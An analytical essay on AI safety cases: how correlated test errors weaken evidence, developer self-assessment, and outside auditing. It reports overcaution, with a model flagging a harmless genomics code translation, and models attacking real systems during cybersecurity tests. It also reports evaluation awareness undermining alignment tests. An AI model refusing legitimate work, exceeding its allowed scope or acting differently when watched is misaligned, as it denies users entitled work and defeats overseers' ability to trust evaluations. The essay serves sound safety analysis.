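Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that companies used to argue implicitly that a frontier model was safe because it couldn't do anything dangerous. Researchers expected this argument to fail as models improved, and developers would then have to show that their safeguards work. This has happened for known biological weapons, where Anthropic now relies on classifiers and restricted access. For new weapons, it still relies partly on the models' lack of ability.

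For example, a case might combine three kinds of evidence that a driverless car travelling at 20 m/s will stop before reaching any obstacle on a certain route. A formal proof shows that the car will stop in time if its brakes can slow it by at least 7 m/s² and its sensors detect the obstacle from far enough away. Tests on a track measure the performance of the brakes and sensors. Driving records help to estimate how often the route is more slippery than the track was. Each piece of evidence supports an assumption behind another, so together they can justify a claim that none of them could justify alone. But they all have to be right, as with the chain of assumptions behind a proxy task.

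### When two methods fail together

Evidence from a second test can also provide a backup when the first misses a danger. If each test misses the danger 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time.

Now suppose both tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and both miss the danger whenever it is. Each test still misses 10% of the time overall, so when the assumption is true it must miss with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The chance that both miss is then

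0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

which is more than five times as high as the developer would think if she treated them as independent. Adding a third test of the same kind brings it down only to about 5.0%, and no number of such tests can bring it below 5%. A much cruder test that misses the danger 20% of the time, but doesn't depend on the assumption, would bring it down to about 1.1%. A developer should therefore often prefer a weak test of a new kind to another good one of the same kind.

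Shared assumptions are easy to overlook when the methods look very different. A simulation and a barrier certificate will both be wrong about a chemical tank if both use the same wrong figure for the largest disturbance. A knowledge test and a laboratory trial can both miss a danger if their designers made the same mistake about how an attacker would proceed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests.

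The company also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the report and admits it may be more common than believed. If it is, the alignment tests would be weaker evidence, and so would the good record of earlier models to the extent that it comes from similar tests. The examination of the training process would be less affected, because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves when watched.

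Incidents outside a simulation can expose an error that several tests share. After models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". This was sensible, though a safety case is supposed to reveal such problems before an incident does.

### The work that a wide margin forbids

Critics object that wide margins block a lot of useful, safe work. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, gives an example from genomics. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA data, and asked Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language. He had already converted several of his laboratory's programs, mostly with the help of Anthropic's weaker Opus models. Fable immediately flagged his request and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. This was very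 probably a false alarm, because translating existing software is very different from making a weapon.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, even with the improved classifier. It defends the broad block as a way to let everyone else use the model sooner. Life scientists can apply for versions with looser biology safeguards.

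This is a reasonable argument for a temporary margin but a weaker one for a permanent margin, because the lost work may include medicines. That loss should be counted, but as with the bridge, reducing the uncertainty usually helps more than reweighing the losses. Better classifiers and checks on who is asking both reduce it, so they are a better answer to Patro than accepting more risk. However, such checks favour people at established institutions, and an independent researcher with a harmless project may struggle to pass them.

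### Developers as their own judges

Another objection is that the companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, and they lose money if that decision delays a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

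Outside testing has not yet removed this problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten working days to test what Opus 5.5 could do, mainly to judge whether it would greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic cited outside testing as consistent with its own conclusion on that question. But METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive.

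Better access may not be enough either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. Safety cases could help if companies publish them in enough detail for outsiders to find the shared assumptions.

The companies have sometimes made decisions against their own commercial interests. Anthropic restricted Opus 4 without proof that it had to, and OpenAI placed Astra in its most serious category for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, who often criticises these judgements, thinks most turn out well. OpenAI also says it wants mandatory national rules based on capabilities, and it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

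The cautious decisions are evidence of good faith, but they don't show how often a company has wrongly judged a model to be below a threshold. An outside assessor couldn't observe the true threshold either, but she would have less reason to hope for a particular answer. She could also insist that the company state, before it runs the test, which result would change its mind.
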